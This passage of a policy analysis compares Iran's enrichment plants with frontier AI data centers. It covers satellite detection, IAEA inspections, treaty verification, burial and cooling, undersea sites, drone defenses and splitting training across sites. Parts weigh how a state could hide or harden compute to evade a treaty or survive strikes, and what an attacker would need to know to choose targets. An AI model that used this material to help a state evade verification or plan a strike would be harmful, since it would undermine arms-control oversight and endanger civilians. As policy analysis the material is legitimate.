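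*The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study, but it does not offer stronger evidence. It used satellite measurements of land surface temperature around data centers. Fortune (2026) reported that the study found average warming of 2 °C across more than 6,000 sites, with warming of up to 9 °C in some cases and effects as far as 10 km away. The study had not been peer reviewed, and the Uptime Institute, a data center advisory firm, notes that it only implicitly attributes the warming to waste heat.

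Masley argues that the satellites were mostly measuring heat from new roofs and paving. The pixels were at least 500 meters on a side, so each blended a building with the land around it. On a sunny day, roofs and roads can easily be 20 °C hotter than grass. Covering a tenth of a pixel with them would raise its average temperature by 2 °C, even with every server off.

Masley also calculates how much the waste heat could warm the ground. Spread evenly over a circle with a radius of 1.6 km, the heat from a 100 MW site comes to 12.5 watts per square meter. Keeping that ground 1.5 °C warmer, as the study found, would take at least 15 watts per square meter, and most of the heat rises and blows away. If 2 to 5 percent of it reached the ground, the warming would be 0.02 to 0.05 °C. Masley cannot explain why the measured temperatures jump around when the data centers open rather than during construction.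 His arithmetic is still a strong reason not to treat the study as proof that satellites can detect data centers by their waste heat.

Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to judge whether a site is operating. Drones avoid the resolution problem, but a foreign government could rarely fly them over a rival's secret project.

Water can also hide waste heat. Teague and colleagues considered a cluster equivalent to 100,000 H100s on the seabed, drawing 150 to 200 MW, and concluded that satellites would probably not detect its heat except in shallow, calm water. They calculate that such a cluster could warm the surface of calm water by about 0.7 °C, or 2.4 °C in summer, compared with natural variations of 0.3 to 0.5 °C in the steadier ocean basins. In most coastal waters, currents would dilute the heat too much for satellites to detect. Satellites have tracked the warm plume from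 a South Korean nuclear plant for up to 100 km, but that plant is rated at about 5,900 MW and releases its water at the surface. HotSat-2's sharper images would help little, because its sensor lacks the pair of longer wavelengths used to measure sea temperature accurately. Teague and colleagues still consider underwater sites an unlikely way to evade a treaty, because large training runs need constant hands-on repairs and outsiders could watch the construction.

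### Why centrifuges give so little away

Bernstein excluded centrifuge plants partly because of their size. He estimated that they have a tenth of the roof area of a diffusion plant with the same capacity, or at most one Landsat-5 pixel. He thought that pixels about 30 meters wide, half the width of Landsat-7's, would be enough for such plants. HotSat-2's pixels are far smaller, and more than 200 of them could fit on a hall much smaller than the ones he had in mind.

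Centrifuge plants give off little heat, which is a more lasting obstacle to identifying them from above. One of the fourteen fans at Omaha can remove as much heat as 500 one-weapon centrifuge plants give off at 29 kW each, or 75 at 200 kW. Even a centrifuge plant that fuels a large power reactor gives off much less heat than one fan can remove. Centrifuge plants therefore don't need a field of chillers, so there would be almost nothing to count using Epoch AI's method.

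A centrifuge plant's heat is also unremarkable for the size of the building. The data center at Ajman is designed for 100 MW over 100,000 square meters, or 1,000 watts per square meter, about six times as much as a typical centrifuge plant. Ventilation also removes some of a centrifuge plant's heat before it can warm the roof. Bernstein estimated that sunshine alone can warm a roof by 10 to 15 °C. On a clear night, a sensitive enough sensor might still show a centrifuge hall as slightly warm, but the same would be true of bakeries, laundries and workshops in every industrial district.

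## Telling what happens inside a known site

Outsiders who have found a building still have to work out what its owner does there. Until June 2025, they had a good idea of what Iran's enrichment plants were doing because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) went inside. The agency visited Iranian nuclear facilities almost daily, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Nobody inspects a rival's data centers this way. Outsiders can estimate how much machinery a data center holds, but they often don't know who is using it or for what.

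### What inspectors knew about Iran's plants

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, explains that under the IAEA's system a state first declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then measure the material on site and compare each building with its declared layout. At an enrichment plant, the uranium in the product and tails should add up to the uranium in the feed, apart from a small amount held up in the pipes, so a large diversion would leave a gap in the accounts. Between visits, cameras record activity in the halls, and seals on cylinders and equipment show whether anyone has opened them.

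Particle samples can also reveal what a plant did before the inspectors arrived. Inspectors wipe surfaces with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the enrichment of individual uranium particles. In January 2023, samples from Fordow contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7 percent, although Iran had declared production only up to 60 percent. Iran blamed unintended fluctuations. During an unannounced visit that month, inspectors found that operators had changed the connections between two cascades without telling the agency.

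These methods gave the agency precise figures. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), Iran had 9,874.9 kilograms of enriched uranium when Israel's attacks began on June 13, 2025. That included 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 percent, compared with 408.6 in mid-May. Inspectors had verified 432.9 of the 440.9 kilograms and estimated the rest from Iran's declarations and the plants' operating records.

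The agency knew much less about what happened outside the declared plants. In February 2021 it lost access to the workshops where Iran makes and assembles centrifuges, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and information. Later that year the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, complained that he could not fully restore surveillance in Iran without access to a workshop at Karaj, according to The Jerusalem Post. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges in the halls, but not any that Iran might have built and stored elsewhere.

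The agency's record elsewhere is also uneven. Baker found that its original system, which focused on declared plants, repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. The stronger system that includes the Additional Protocol has had no known major failure, but few states are known to have committed a serious violation while under it.

### What the agency can verify now

The IAEA stopped its inspections when the June 2025 attacks began and decided by the end of that month to withdraw its inspectors. In September, Grossi and Iran's foreign minister agreed in Cairo on how inspections could resume. Iran then let inspectors into several undamaged facilities, including the Tehran Research Reactor, but not into the bombed ones, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran canceled the agreement in November 2025. The United States and Israel attacked again on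 February 28, 2026, and since then Iran has admitted inspectors only to the Bushehr nuclear power plant.

In the agency's latest report, dated November 13, 2026, Grossi wrote that inspectors could not rule out that declared material had been diverted from Iran's civilian program, according to The Business Times. This does not mean that Iran has diverted any. The agency said in June that it could not verify whether Iran had suspended enrichment, or how much enriched uranium and how many centrifuges it had, and it still has no access to the plants. On November 19 the United States, Britain, France and Germany again pressed Iran to readmit inspectors (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

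The agency now studies the bombed plants with commercial satellite images, much as Epoch AI studies data centers. In March 2026 it saw damage to the entrance buildings of the main plant at Natanz. A month earlier it had reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium. The agency could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying, so it asked to inspect the tunnels, and Iran refused. In October Grossi told the UN Security Council that remote monitoring had found no sign of repair or rebuilding at the damaged sites. But he added that "nothing replaces access to the facilities", according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites* (2026).

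The agency knows even less about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan. Iran declared it just before the June 2025 attacks, which prevented the first inspection. Iran says the plant was also attacked, but the agency cannot check this because it does not know exactly where the plant is.

Iran's reasons for refusing access also matter for AI. Deputy foreign minister Kazem Gharibabadi said in November that the IAEA's request was probably meant to find out how well American weapons had worked, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026). Iran also accuses the United States and Israel of using the inspectors' legal authority as cover for military strikes. The Business Times notes that military action followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. This timing does not prove the accusation, but a state that expects more bombing has a reason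 to withhold accurate knowledge of its plants, because that knowledge would help an attacker.

### What satellite images leave out at a data center

Images do not show which chips a data center contains, or even whether they are AI chips. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its researchers usually infer the chip type from estimates of what the owner has bought, assuming that chips enter service about three months after their sale. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, for example, they would assume a mix of two generations of Google's own AI chips. They then calculate the number of chips:

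Number of chips = IT power / (power per chip × overhead for other equipment)

The overhead factor is 1.74 for most chips not made by Nvidia. At that factor, 100 MW of IT power would support about 57,000 chips rated at 1,000 watts, or 82,000 rated at 700 watts. The calculation assumes that the building contains AI chips, so the result cannot be used as evidence that they are there. The assumption is reasonable for a site with exceptionally dense cooling, or one whose owner has announced an AI project, but it is riskier for an ordinary cloud data center.

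The tenants are often unknown too. Even after a perfect analysis of a site, Epoch AI says, "we sometimes still don't know who uses it, and what portion they use". Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing capacity from companies such as Oracle and Amazon, and the arrangement for a particular site is often secret. Sites with different owners can also be close together. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI's researchers also found Amazon and Microsoft sites.

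Knowing a data center's tenant doesn't reveal what the tenant is doing there, because a developer can use the same chips to train a new model, run experiments or serve customers. Epoch AI believes that most frontier training runs use 8-bit floating-point numbers, and that formats such as 4-bit integers are more likely when a finished model serves customers. But satellite images can't show which format the chips are using.

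Electricity records might offer some clues if an outsider could get them. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart judge that identifying a chip's work from its power use alone would probably be difficult if a well-resourced state wanted to mislead the observer. Temporary access to the code would make this easier, because analysts could record the power use of known tasks and compare their measurements of the chip with those records.

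Governments can learn more than Epoch AI does, because they have spies and can intercept communications. Companies also reveal a lot. Crusoe, which developed the Abilene site that OpenAI uses, published figures for the site's power capacity and number of chips, and Elon Musk has posted about the Colossus data centers. A secret state project would presumably disclose less.

### Why this matters for an attack on one project

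An attacker would need to know what each site was doing to stop a particular training run, but not to reduce a country's total computing capacity. Suppose a country has four similar sites and the run is at one of them. An attacker that chose one site at random would have a 25 percent chance of hitting the right one. To be certain of stopping the run, it would have to destroy all four, even though three-quarters of that capacity had no part in the run.

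Iran's enrichment plants did not pose this problem, because all of their halls enriched uranium. The halls differed in size and in the machines they contained, but losing any working hall reduced Iran's enrichment capacity.

Choosing the wrong target could also seriously harm civilians. A cloud data center may run hospital records, payments and government services alongside AI, or have no connection with the feared project. The victims could include customers in other countries, even the attacker's own. Proponents of sabotage want the target state to see it as a limited response to one dangerous project, but destroying ordinary services would look more like an attack on the state's economy.

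An attacker might not know whether its strike on a data center had succeeded. Images would show a wrecked building, but not whether the training run the attacker feared was still there or had already moved. The attacker might then have to strike again or accept the kind of uncertainty the IAEA has had to accept about much of Iran's program since June 2025.

### What AI verification would add

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for checking projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. The system would have to establish that declared work is what the owner says it is, and that the owner is not secretly using other chips at known or hidden data centers. The paper describes six layers of verification, each meant to work largely independently of the others.

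| Layer | How it would help | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Chips log their activity for confidential analysis | Suppliers may be untrustworthy, and insecure chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Inspectors compare data passing between chips with the declared work | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Sensors, such as power meters | Inspectors check whether declared work accounts for all computing use | Technical problems remain unsolved |
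| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations | Success depends on how many people are involved and how loyal they are |
| Interviews with staff | Inconsistent answers expose violations | Staff may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Spies and intercepted communications reveal violations | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

Baker and colleagues consider satellite images less robust than any of these and would use them only as a supplement.

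One method, compute accounting, resembles the IAEA's accounting of uranium. The owner keeps a record of what each chip has done. Inspectors rerun samples of the declared work on computers that both sides trust and check that the results match. The owner must then show that the chips had too little time left over for a forbidden training run. For example, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors can account for 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 would keep all the chips busy for only 30 hours.

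Scher and Thiergart say that inspectors with access could start simpler checks right away, counting chips and installing cameras to make sure that none left the building. They would prioritize tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, partly because few companies make advanced chips. Developers may be able to split a training run among many sites, so inspectors might have to monitor clusters of only 5,000 chips.

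They also suggest limiting the connections between groups of chips. For instance, 128 chips could exchange data quickly with one another but have only a slow connection to the outside. The chips could still answer customers' questions in text, but could not efficiently join a large training run. Inspectors could check the connections without seeing the owner's code.

Most of these methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect that states could probably get around the chip features, taps and sensors until researchers solve several technical problems. Whistleblower programs and interviews need less preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they review need years of research, although physical access can often substitute for missing technology.

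Computing is also harder to check after the fact than enrichment. Uranium particles can stay on a surface long after the gas has gone, but a completed training run leaves no comparable residue. Inspectors who arrived after the run would have to rely on logs and saved files, which the owner could delete or falsify. To avoid depending on those records, inspectors would need monitoring equipment in place before the run began.

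The largest difference is legal. Much of what outsiders knew about Iran's plants came from inspections under a safeguards agreement in force since 1974. As of October 2026, no treaty gave foreign inspectors a right to enter a rival's AI data centers. Baker (2023) is cautiously optimistic that states could accept such inspections. Nearly all states have disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. The strongest nuclear inspection systems also grew out of weaker ones, so AI inspections could begin with incomplete coverage.

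But threats of sabotage could make an agreement harder to reach. An owner that feared an attack would have good reason not to tell inspectors which data center was training its most important model. Unless states reach an agreement anyway, an attacker would have to choose targets without inspections like those that made Iran's declared plants so well understood.

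## Burial and hardening

Iran put its two main enrichment plants underground, one beneath concrete and earth and the other inside a mountain, and strikes since June 2025 have tested the protection of both. The publicly known large AI data centers are above ground. Their owners could bury the chips, but a large cluster gives off so much heat that part of the site would have to stay at the surface.

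### How Iran covered its plants

Iran built the enrichment halls at Natanz in a pit and covered them with concrete and earth. Most published descriptions put the cover's thickness at between 8 and just over 20 meters. Albright and Faragasso, in *Post-Attack Assessment of the First 12 Days of Israeli and U.S. Strikes*, count more than 18,400 centrifuges underground before the attacks and about 700 in a pilot plant above ground. The underground machines mainly enriched uranium to just under 5 percent. By Iran Watch's figures, reaching that level takes more than two-thirds of the work needed to reach weapon grade. The pilot plant tested new centrifuges and also enriched uranium to 60 percent.

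Fordow is much deeper, with 80 to 90 meters of rock above its two main halls according to most outside estimates. Albright and Faragasso write that the Amad Plan, Iran's nuclear weapons program of the early 2000s, started Fordow as a secret site for enriching low-enriched uranium from Natanz to weapon grade. That last stage needs far fewer machines, so Iran could put it under a mountain and leave most of the work near the surface.

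Air defenses did not protect either plant. Israel won control of the air but had no weapon that could reach halls as deep as Fordow's, according to *Damage to Iran's Nuclear Program*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies. The United States had such a weapon and bombed Fordow on June 22, 2025, nine days after Israel's campaign began.

### Natanz since June 2025

Israel struck Natanz on June 13, destroying the above-ground pilot plant and the equipment that supplied the site with electricity. Satellite images clearly show the damage. Iran had repaired neither five months later, according to *Comprehensive Updated Assessment of Iranian Nuclear Sites*, by Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso of the Institute for Science and International Security. Much of the independent evidence about these plants comes from this institute, a Washington think tank founded by Albright,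 a former UN nuclear inspector.

Nobody has published an inspection of the underground centrifuge hall at Natanz, so the damage there can only be inferred, and the number of centrifuges that broke is unknown. Albright and Faragasso first judged that the loss of power had probably damaged them. A centrifuge rotor turns so fast that operators have to slow it down under control, and one that coasts to a stop on its own can vibrate until it breaks. If this happened at Natanz, burial did not protect the centrifuges, even though the attack never hit them directly.

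Chips withstand power cuts better than centrifuges do. An outage stops a training run and erases the work done since the last saved copy, but it rarely ruins the chips.

Images from June 14 showed two or three small craters above the halls. Albright and Faragasso concluded that weapons had probably gone through the roof as well, though Israeli officials were unsure how well the weapons had worked. The IAEA said that the main hall "appears to have been attacked using ground-penetrating munitions". On June 22 the United States dropped two GBU-57s, its heaviest bunker-busting bombs, and images showed a new hole directly above the hall. By September 2025 the IAEA had reported "indications of direct impacts on the underground enrichment halls".

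Iran's behavior also suggests that the plant is idle. It filled and capped the hole, and in late summer it spread at least 19 of the cooling system's chillers around the complex. Albright and colleagues think Iran was protecting the chillers, which are hard to replace, from another attack. They point out that a working plant would have needed them.

Natanz came under attack again in 2026. On March 2 the Institute reported two strikes on access points to the underground plant (Khaleej Times, *Satellite imagery shows apparent attack on Iranian nuclear site, report says*, 2026). These strikes probably caused the damage to entrance buildings that the IAEA saw that month. According to a later Institute analysis reported by The Jerusalem Post, the 2026 campaign otherwise did little new damage to the enrichment plants and concentrated on sites for making the weapon itself. The attackers may have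 believed that the plants were already out of action, or may not have known what was left to hit.

### Fordow since June 2025

The United States dropped twelve GBU-57s on Fordow and two on Natanz. Images of Fordow show six holes in the mountain, in two groups of three. Albright and Faragasso matched the holes to Iranian plans of the plant that Israel had captured, and concluded that the bombing had severely damaged or destroyed it. The holes are visible and their positions are nearly certain, but the condition of the centrifuges is inferred from them.

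Officials have been about as cautious as the analysts, apart from Donald Trump, who said the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's program. On June 23 the IAEA reported that "very significant damage is expected to have occurred", according to Scientific American. The agency still used the word "expected" in its September report because its inspectors had not been inside. Its director general, Rafael Grossi, said he believed the centrifuges were "no longer operational", and Israel's atomic energy commission called the site "inoperable", according to WBHM's *Obliterated?*. Both descriptions are weaker than "destroyed", since centrifuges can stop working without the hall around them collapsing. In the same article Albright said it might be hard to find out what had happened "unless someone goes in".

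According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the Defense Intelligence Agency's early assessment, which leaked within days, was less favorable than Trump's, and the White House called it "flat-out wrong".

Iran has done little at the site since. In July 2025 it built roads to the holes, briefly put up a crane, then filled the holes in and left. In November the tunnel entrances were still full of the soil Iran had packed into them just before the attack, so Albright and colleagues think nobody had entered through them. A restart would also require a new ventilation system. In July 2026 new satellite images still showed little movement at Fordow or Natanz, according to Ynet's *Iran's 'insurance policy'?* (2026).

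Iran may have removed some of the equipment before the strike. A satellite had photographed a line of trucks outside one of Fordow's entrances, and many observers thought that Iran was taking uranium or centrifuges out. Albright and Faragasso suggest that Iran may instead have believed Fordow was invulnerable and been bringing valuables in.

At Isfahan, where American cruise missiles hit the entrances to the storage tunnels, outsiders know even less about the interior. Iran has since reinforced one entrance and placed two thick barriers in front of it, apparently to keep a missile from flying straight in. The barriers also force Iranian vehicles to curve around a building to reach the entrance. Such visible hardening can help an opponent find valuable targets. Albright and colleagues infer from the effort at Isfahan that something very valuable is inside, perhaps the highly enriched uranium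 or the new enrichment plant whose location Iran has not declared.

Fordow's depth put the plant beyond the reach of one of its two attackers but did not save it from the other. It also made the damage harder to confirm, which matters to an attacker deciding whether to strike again.

### Pickaxe Mountain

Iran began work on another mountain site in 2020, well before these strikes. Pickaxe Mountain, or Kuh-e Kolang Gaz La, is about 2 kilometers south of Natanz. Iran said then that the tunnels would hold a centrifuge assembly plant. Albright and colleagues estimate the plant's planned output at several thousand centrifuges a year and think the halls are also large enough for enrichment.

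The Pickaxe site is probably deeper than Fordow, but the published figures are weak evidence. The Daily Wire cites an Institute estimate that the tunnels are at least 100 meters down. The Jerusalem Post compares the heights of the two mountains, which are 1,608 meters above sea level at Pickaxe and about 960 meters at Fordow. These heights are a poor measure of protection because the thickness of the rock overhead also depends on how high up the tunnels start. Albright has said that the site may be even harder to destroy than Fordow, though no attack on it has tested that judgment.

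Construction at the mountain south of Natanz has picked up over the past year. Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso (2025) reported in *Update on Iran’s Mountain Facilities South of the Natanz Enrichment Plant* that activity in September 2025 was much the same as before the June war. By November Iran had finished a security wall around the base of the mountain and piled more rock over a tunnel entrance. In July 2026 FDD (2026), a Washington policy group that favors pressure on Iran, relayed the Institute's finding that work inside the tunnels was continuing. Bermudez (2026) then found more construction activity in 2026 than in any earlier year, in *New Satellite Imagery Analysis Reveals an Uptick in 2026 Construction Activity*.

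Bermudez and his colleagues at CSIS studied six years of images of Pickaxe Mountain, the latest from August 9, 2026. They think Iran has moved from digging to building inside the mountain, according to NDTV's *"Surge In Construction" Seen At Iran's Suspected Nuke Site At Pickaxe Mountain* (2026). They could not confirm or refute an Israeli intelligence claim that Iran moved centrifuges and parts there in the fall of 2025. The site could become an assembly plant, an enrichment plant or a replacement for the metalworking facilities that Iran lost at Isfahan.

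Iran says that no nuclear work takes place at Pickaxe Mountain and has not answered the IAEA's request for access, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Trump désigne Pickaxe Mountain comme cible en cas de reprise des frappes* (2026). On November 26, 2026, Trump named Pickaxe as the first target if strikes resume, but said the United States had seen no real activity there. This is compatible with the CSIS findings if he meant nuclear activity, since the trucks and fresh rock show that Iran is building something but don't show that anything is operating.

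Deep burial also takes years. Iran's work at the site is still unfinished six years after it began. The record for IT power at a single AI data center is doubling every ten months, and at that pace it would grow more than a hundredfold in six years. The trend may well not last that long, but today's largest cluster might still no longer be worth protecting by the time a company finished digging a bunker for it.

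### Whether a gigawatt would fit

Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that frontier data centers are too "large and heat-emitting" to place underground easily contains two separate objections. Size is the weaker one. Data centers hold their chips in racks, cabinets about the size of a large refrigerator. Suppose that each rack draws 130 kW and takes up 3 square meters, including its share of the aisle. For 1 GW of IT power:

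1,000,000 kW / 130 kW ≈ 7,700 racks

7,700 × 3 m² ≈ 23,000 m²

Assuming one square meter per centrifuge, as Iran Watch does, the centrifuges underground at Natanz by 2025 took up about 18,400 square meters. A gigawatt of chips would need only about a quarter more floor space.

An estimate of 23,000 square meters for a buried 1 GW data center is too low, because it assumes that every rack draws 130 kW and takes up only 3 square meters. A rack of 72 recent Nvidia chips draws roughly 130 kW, but most racks draw far less. Microsoft's Project Natick, an underwater trial, ran 12 racks on 240 kW, or 20 kW each. At that density, 1 GW would take 50,000 racks and 150,000 square meters. The 3 square meters also leave out rooms for power equipment, pumps and storage. The data center at Ajman has 1,000 watts per square meter over the whole site, which gives an upper figure of one square kilometer for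 1 GW. A builder going underground would pack the equipment much more tightly than that, because excavating rock costs much more than land, but would still need well above 23,000 square meters.

### Getting the heat out

Heat is the more serious objection. Water is the obvious way to carry it out of a mountain, because a cubic meter of water absorbs about 4.18 million joules for each degree Celsius it warms, the value that Teague and colleagues use in their study of underwater data centers. If the water warms by 10 °C, 1 GW needs:

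1,000,000,000 W / (4,180,000 J/m³ per °C × 10 °C) ≈ 24 m³ a second

The data center's cooling water would fill an Olympic swimming pool in under two minutes. At a flow speed of 2 meters a second, it would need an inlet pipe and an outlet pipe, each about 4 meters across. The centrifuge plant that makes one weapon's worth of uranium a year uses 29 kW and needs 0.7 liters of cooling water a second, about as much as a few kitchen taps supply.

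Every row of the table assumes the same 10 °C of warming. The Natanz row also assumes that each machine draws 200 watts, which is Habib's figure for a Pakistani design, so it is only a rough guide.

| | Power | Floor for the machines | Water needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge plant, one weapon a year | 29 to 200 kW | About 1,000 m² | 0.7 to 4.8 liters a second |
| Underground plant at Natanz, June 2025 | About 3.7 MW | 18,400 m² | 88 liters a second |
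| AI cluster with dense racks | 1 GW | 23,000 m² | 24,000 liters a second |

For nearly the same floor, the AI cluster gives off about 270 times as much heat as the centrifuges at Natanz.

Letting the water warm by 20 °C instead of 10 °C would halve the flow, but it would still be very large. Storing the heat underground would work only for a short time. At 10 °C of warming, a week's heat would need more than 14 million cubic meters of water, and large training runs last for weeks or months. The heat must eventually go into a river, the sea or the air, and releasing it into the air requires the same fields of cooling equipment that Epoch AI counts in overhead images.

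The site's transmission lines or power station would also remain at the surface. Putting the power station underground would make the cooling problem worse, because a plant that turns 40 percent of its fuel's energy into electricity gives off 1.5 GW of heat for every gigawatt of electricity it delivers.

Burial could still protect the chips, which are the most expensive part of the site. An attack limited to the surface might stop a buried cluster, but the owner would keep the hardware and could restart it after repairs. The same attack on a centrifuge hall could also destroy the centrifuges, if Albright and Faragasso are right about the power loss at Natanz. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that burial is difficult, though more because of heat than floor space. Their argument is weaker if they mean that burial would achieve nothing.

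### Bunkers and mines

Companies already run data centers underground, but mostly in spaces that someone else dug. Miller (2026) describes several in *Inside the World of Underground Data Bunkers*. Pionen, about 100 feet (30 meters) below Stockholm, began as a civil defense bunker in 1943, and its operator, Bahnhof, is converting a second wartime bunker in Gothenburg. The best-known site in North America is a former limestone mine at Boyers, Pennsylvania, that belongs to Iron Mountain, a records company. It holds a data center and a vast archive of documents and media. Miller says going underground is expensive and does not suit every customer or region.

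These sites show that ordinary servers can run safely in rock. They are poor evidence that a frontier cluster could, because it would be far larger and hotter than a facility built to store records or host websites. The Boyers mine stays at 53 to 55 °F (about 12 to 13 °C) all year, which helps preserve film. But a gigawatt of chips would soon warm the surrounding rock, which conducts heat too slowly to replace a cooling system.

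Military bunkers have the same limitation. Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, built inside granite to survive a nuclear attack, has housed command and communications systems since 1967. Commanders use its computers to get information and communicate, not to run a single calculation on tens of thousands of chips for months.

### The seabed

Seawater cools a data center better than rock does. In its first trial, at a depth of 11 meters, Microsoft's Project Natick used only 3 percent of its power for cooling. In the second, 864 servers sat on the seabed off Orkney for two years, and less than 1 percent of them failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Teague and colleagues report that the nitrogen inside the capsule and the lack of people bumping into things probably explain the difference. Microsoft ended the project in 2024.

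Existing underwater data centers are tiny compared with those used for frontier AI. Natick's second capsule drew 240 kW. In May 2026, the Chinese company Highlander opened a partly submerged facility off Shanghai that was running at 2.3 MW, with 24 MW planned. Other companies have announced capsules of roughly 0.5 to 2 MW, but Teague and colleagues found no independent proof that one prominent firm, Subsea Cloud, has any in operation.

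A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents would need 150 to 200 MW, including about 70 MW for the H100 chips themselves. At 2 MW per capsule, which is more than any verified underwater capsule has reached, the cluster would need 75 to 100 capsules spread over 1.7 to 9 hectares. With capsules of Natick's power, it would need more than 600.

An undersea data center could get enough power and cooling, since submarine cables already carry gigawatts and the surrounding water removes the heat. The main obstacle is repair. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. Many common faults need a technician to clean or reseat an optical connector, and filling the vessel with nitrogen, as Natick did, would not prevent them.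 A government could install many spare chips and connections instead of making repairs, but Teague and colleagues expect that the run would still fall far behind schedule.

Replacing the hardware would also be awkward, because a sealed capsule is meant to stay underwater for three to five years, while new AI chips appear every 12 to 18 months. Building dozens of pressure hulls would occupy shipyards that other governments already watch, and laying the power cables would occupy some of the perhaps 20 to 30 ships in the world that are large enough.

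Teague and colleagues conclude that a state trying to evade a treaty would find it easier to build on land, underground or in an industrial building, than on the seabed. They are considering concealment, but the seabed may not protect a facility from attack either. They cite the 2022 explosions that wrecked the Nord Stream gas pipelines, which showed that saboteurs can reach large undersea structures and that investigators may struggle to prove who sent them.

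### Protecting data centers above ground

Until Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Gulf in March 2026, most data center owners worried more about burglars and hackers than explosives. Michael Deng, a Bloomberg analyst, says in Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* that even Gulf states had taken physical resilience "for granted for the longest time".

The available protections are already used at other military and industrial sites. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) lists reinforced construction, underground facilities, drone jamming, and air defense. It describes all of them as costly and warns that they may not reliably protect against sustained swarms of cheap drones or disruption of the power supply. When Brookings published the paper in August, it still treated these measures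 as options for governments and developers to study, and it planned further papers over the following nine months.

Joe Dominguez, who runs the American power company Constellation, asked Axios who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could take out. The comparison exaggerates what one small drone can do to a site covering many hectares, but an insurer has to consider hundreds of drones, and an air defense missile can cost far more than the drone it shoots down. Axios counted nearly 3,000 data centers under construction or planned in the United States in late 2025, far more than any government is likely to defend with missiles.

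Some companies would rather put data centers in orbit. Jeff Thornburg, who runs the spacecraft company Portal Space Systems, told Axios that planning to defend them should start now, before anyone has launched thousands.

Partial protection can still be worth buying. Take Dominguez's $20 billion facility and suppose that hardening costs 1 percent of its value, or $200 million. The money is well spent if it lowers the chance of losing the whole site by more than one percentage point over its lifetime:

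0.01 × $20 billion = $200 million

The 1 percent is only an illustration, and real attacks are more likely to cause partial damage than total loss. But the calculation shows that protection can be far from perfect and still pay for itself in a region where war is a realistic prospect, though the same spending would probably be wasted where war is unlikely.

Fordow also suggests a strategic reason to harden data centers. The mountain above it protected it from Israel's weapons, though not from those of the United States. Similarly, a data center that could withstand small drones would be safe from many militias and weaker states. The remaining attackers would have to use heavier weapons, which are harder to disown and more likely to start a war. That might deter a government that had hoped to keep its attack small and deniable.

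This argument is weaker between the United States and China, which are at the center of the debate over sabotaging AI projects. Both have powerful missiles, so reinforced walls would mostly raise the number of missiles needed for each site. That increase would matter little against a single target but considerably more against the hundreds that Mazarr expects.

Hendrycks and Khoja worry that a rival could read hardening as preparation for a dash to superintelligence. That risk seems real for a deep bunker, because its builder must expect a serious attack and be willing to spend years preparing. It seems much smaller for drone defenses at a commercial site in the Gulf, where the owner has an obvious reason to want them.

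## Spreading the work over many sites

An owner that cannot protect one large site can divide the work among several, so that losing one removes only part of the capacity. A centrifuge plant can be divided with little loss because each cascade works independently. The chips in a training run are harder to separate because they have to keep exchanging data, though researchers have sharply reduced the amount they need to exchange since 2023.

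### Why centrifuge plants divide easily

Each cascade needs gas and power but nothing from the other cascades, so operators could move half of a plant's cascades to another town without changing what any of them does. Separative work adds up, so two plants of 2,500 SWU a year do the same work as one plant of 5,000, enough for about one weapon. The smallest unit that works alone is a single cascade. An Iranian cascade with 174 of the country's oldest machines, at 0.8 SWU each, contributes about 140 SWU a year, or just under 3 percent of the 5,000 SWU.

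Enrichment plants don't need a data link between them, and material has to move between sites only if the owner divides the work by enrichment level, as Iran planned to do when it designed Fordow to finish enriching uranium from Natanz. The quantities are small. At 60 percent enrichment, about 42 kilograms of uranium contains the 25 kilograms of uranium-235 that the IAEA counts as significant for a weapon. A shipment that arrives a week late doesn't disrupt the cascades.

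The main drawback of splitting a plant is that each site needs its own equipment for feeding gas in and drawing it off, its own piping, pumps and power supply, its own guards, and trained operators on every shift. Ten small plants therefore need more staff than one large plant with the same total number of centrifuges. They also leave more traces, because each has its own building, purchases and deliveries, and more people know about the program. Dividing enrichment between Natanz and Fordow did not protect either plant in June 2025, because the attackers knew where both were and could reach them.

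### Why chips have to keep in step

*Agora* (2026), a paper about training over the internet, describes ordinary training as a series of barriers. Every copy of the model begins a step with identical weights, processes its own share of the data, and calculates how the weights should change. The copies then exchange these changes, called gradients, and all apply the same combined update. None can begin the next step until the slowest copy has sent its gradients. Without the exchange, the copies would become different models.

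The amount of data is easy to estimate. Take a model with one trillion parameters (individual weights) and two bytes per parameter in each update, sent over a link that carries one terabit a second:

1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 TB = 16 terabits

16 terabits / 1 terabit a second = 16 seconds

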